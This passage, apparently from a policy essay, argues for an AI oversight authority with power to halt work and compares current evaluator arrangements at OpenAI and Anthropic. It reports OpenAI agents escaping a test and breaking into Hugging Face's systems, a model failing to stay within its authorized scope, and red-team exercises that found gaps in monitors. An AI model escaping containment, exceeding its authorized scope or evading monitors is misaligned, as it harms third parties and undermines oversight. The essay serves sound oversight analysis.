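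Assessors also have limited contact with staff. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a reprint of an NPR report. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

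Employees may be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three people for violating its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but an evaluator needs a channel that employees can use without guessing which conversations are allowed.

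Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI had also set out principles for assessors in September, including time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. This delay is sensible when a finding would help an attacker, but it should have a fixed end, since otherwise a slow repair can keep the finding secret indefinitely.

### The White House accord and state legislation

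On September 29, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported. CNBC noted that it was still unclear who would pay the evaluators, how much access they would get and whom they would report to.

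Since then, both Anthropic and OpenAI have linked their evaluator programs to the accord. OpenAI's announcement presented its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company can easily satisfy such a vague promise, because a six-week assessment with restricted access and six people with employee-like access both count as working with an independent evaluator.

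A law could set firmer terms that companies could not drop when competition became harder. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary but would give a developer some protection in injury lawsuits. If developers could choose among competing certifiers, the system would repeat the flaw in Gujarat's pollution audits, where lenient auditors won business. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors enroll with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest. This could make auditors more trustworthy, but neither bill, as introduced, gave an auditor authority over training or release. Illinois's SB 315 and any later state law should also be judged by whether someone can act on a bad audit result before the model is in use.

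### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the agents' behavior and published their findings on August 26.

OpenAI first gave the three researchers two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI. The visits add up to at most 18 person-days on site. A routine peer review of a US nuclear plant takes about 200 person-days, with about 20 people on site for two working weeks. The comparison understates the AI researchers' effort because they could also work off site, but they were investigating an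 actual emergency, not doing a routine review.

They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, and they acknowledged in their report that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigation still achieved more than the engineers worried about the shuttle's O-rings did, because it gave the public an account that OpenAI had not written.

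Barkett and colleagues recommend an investigator modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can investigate without a company's invitation. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations in court, but if even some of them are right, an investigator who comes only by invitation will see mainly the incidents that have already become public. A lawsuit can compel a company to hand over evidence, but it usually comes after the harm.

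### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release a new AI model in October. It shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). No external authority forced the company to stop, and it did so despite strong commercial pressure.

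OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is evidence against the most pessimistic view, that a developer will always find a reason to proceed. It is weaker evidence that the company would stop again. The decision followed a summer of public incidents, when attention to safety was unusually high, and OpenAI could keep selling its older models in the meantime. NASA similarly had another capsule available when it chose caution with Starliner. Stopping would be harder if a rival had just overtaken OpenAI and the results were ambiguous. The executives who shelved the model could also bring it back without any outsider agreeing that the problem was fixed.

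### What an authority over AI could decide

An AI authority could begin with containment (whether an agent can get out of its test environment) and monitoring (whether the company would notice if it tried). The US Navy's submarine safety program has a similarly limited scope, covering only watertight integrity and recovery from flooding. Certifying that a model is safe would not be a useful starting point, because nobody knows how to measure that. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is very difficult to infer much from test results about behavior outside the specific settings tested.

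Outsiders can already test some of this. In early 2026, METR staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported similar results from a three-week exercise it carried out with Redwood at OpenAI. These tests show that a small team can find vulnerabilities the developers missed, but they don't show how many remain.

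Suppose an authority requires a monitor to detect at least 90 percent of planted misbehavior before a developer starts a large run in which agents can use the internet. The authority's engineers plant 100 attempts, and the monitor detects 82. The 95 percent interval runs from about 73 to 88 percent, so bad luck probably doesn't explain the shortfall. The developer's head of research asks for a waiver because a competitor will release its model in three weeks.

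The authority's engineer refuses internet access but lets the team train the model offline for 30 days. The head of research may appeal in writing to a committee of the board, but he would need evidence about the monitor, and the competitor's schedule would not count. His team fixes the gaps, and the engineer tests the monitor again with attempts the team has not seen. Under the current arrangements, an embedded evaluator could run the same first test and report the result, but the developer could still start the run the next morning.

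The authority could sit inside the company, outside it, or partly in both. Barkett and colleagues want an internal safety organization with a power to halt releases that managers under pressure to ship cannot override, and outside evaluators who do not depend on the developer for money or access. An internal authority can decide quickly and has the experts, but the company can abolish it the next time it revises its policy. One solution would be to require an outside body's consent before the company changes the authority's powers, budget or leadership. This requirement would need legal force, because the company could drop a voluntary promise in the same revision.

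### Objections and replies

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. Thirty reviewers at $500,000 each would cost $15 million a year, and METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Anthropic expects to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years, so the reviewers would cost about 7.5 percent of its average yearly safety spending. The harder problem is preventing a developer from reducing the funding after a bad report. A fixed levy on all large developers, paid into a common pool, would do this.

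Secrecy is a better argument for limits on access. A stolen training method could help a competitor or a hostile government, and evaluators are targets too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on site and on company computers. They can also publish conclusions without the secret details, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR (2026), the four companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control. Neither measure is a reason to hide a developer's safety practices from an authorized reviewer.

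Capture is harder to prevent. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and both companies still choose their reviewers. An evaluator whose work depends on continued access has a reason to soften its criticism even if it takes no fee. Individual reviewers may also hope for a job at the company, which is probably why OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods. Fixed terms and appointment by a body that represents none of the developers would help more. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, where examiners work inside the largest banks, but those examiners are sent by a regulator and the banks cannot decline them.

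Developers also worry about slower progress, and an authority that never delayed anything would be pointless. According to Reuters, AI companies promote evaluators as a way to advance safely without slowing development, which is plausible only while evaluators cannot stop anything. An authority can keep delays short by publishing its requirements in advance, meeting deadlines for its own decisions and approving work with conditions. If it covered every large US developer, none would lose ground to a domestic rival by complying. It would not bind foreign competitors, so part of the objection about competition would remain.

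The shortage of reviewers may be the most serious practical obstacle. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", a security executive said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He sells security services, but the Hugging Face investigators' reliance on AI agents supports his point. METR works for both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect the oversight of both. Nuclear utilities deal with a similar shortage by lending staff to review other companies' plants. AI developers could do the same for containment and monitoring, with conflict-of-interest rules and a permanent staff to lead the teams. Until there are enough qualified reviewers, it is safer for an authority to check a few requirements thoroughly than to sign off on everything.

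### How the arrangements compare

The first row shows the powers that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted for NASA's technical authority, and the other rows show how closely each arrangement matches them.

| Arrangement | Controls requirements and waivers | Appointment and money | Access to evidence | Can halt work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical authority | Yes | Independent of the program | Own engineers and analysis | Yes, by refusing a waiver or verification |
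| Developers' own frameworks | The developer does | The developer's | Full, but internal | Only the developer |
| Safety cases before training | The developer does, unless an outsider must accept the case | The developer's | Depends on what the case contains | Only if someone else can reject the case |
| METR at Anthropic | No | Anthropic chose METR, which takes no fee | Close to an employee's | No, but it can publish |
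| Assessors at OpenAI | No | OpenAI chose them; METR takes no fee | Limited by subject, time and approved contacts | No, but they can publish within limits |
| White House accord | No | Companies choose; funding unsettled | Unspecified | No |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, as introduced | No | State approval or enrollment of certifiers and auditors | Depends on the certification or audit | No |
| Hugging Face investigation | No | By OpenAI's invitation; METR takes no fee | Six days on site | No, but it published findings |
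| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI did | OpenAI's | OpenAI's own tests | Yes, and OpenAI can reverse it |
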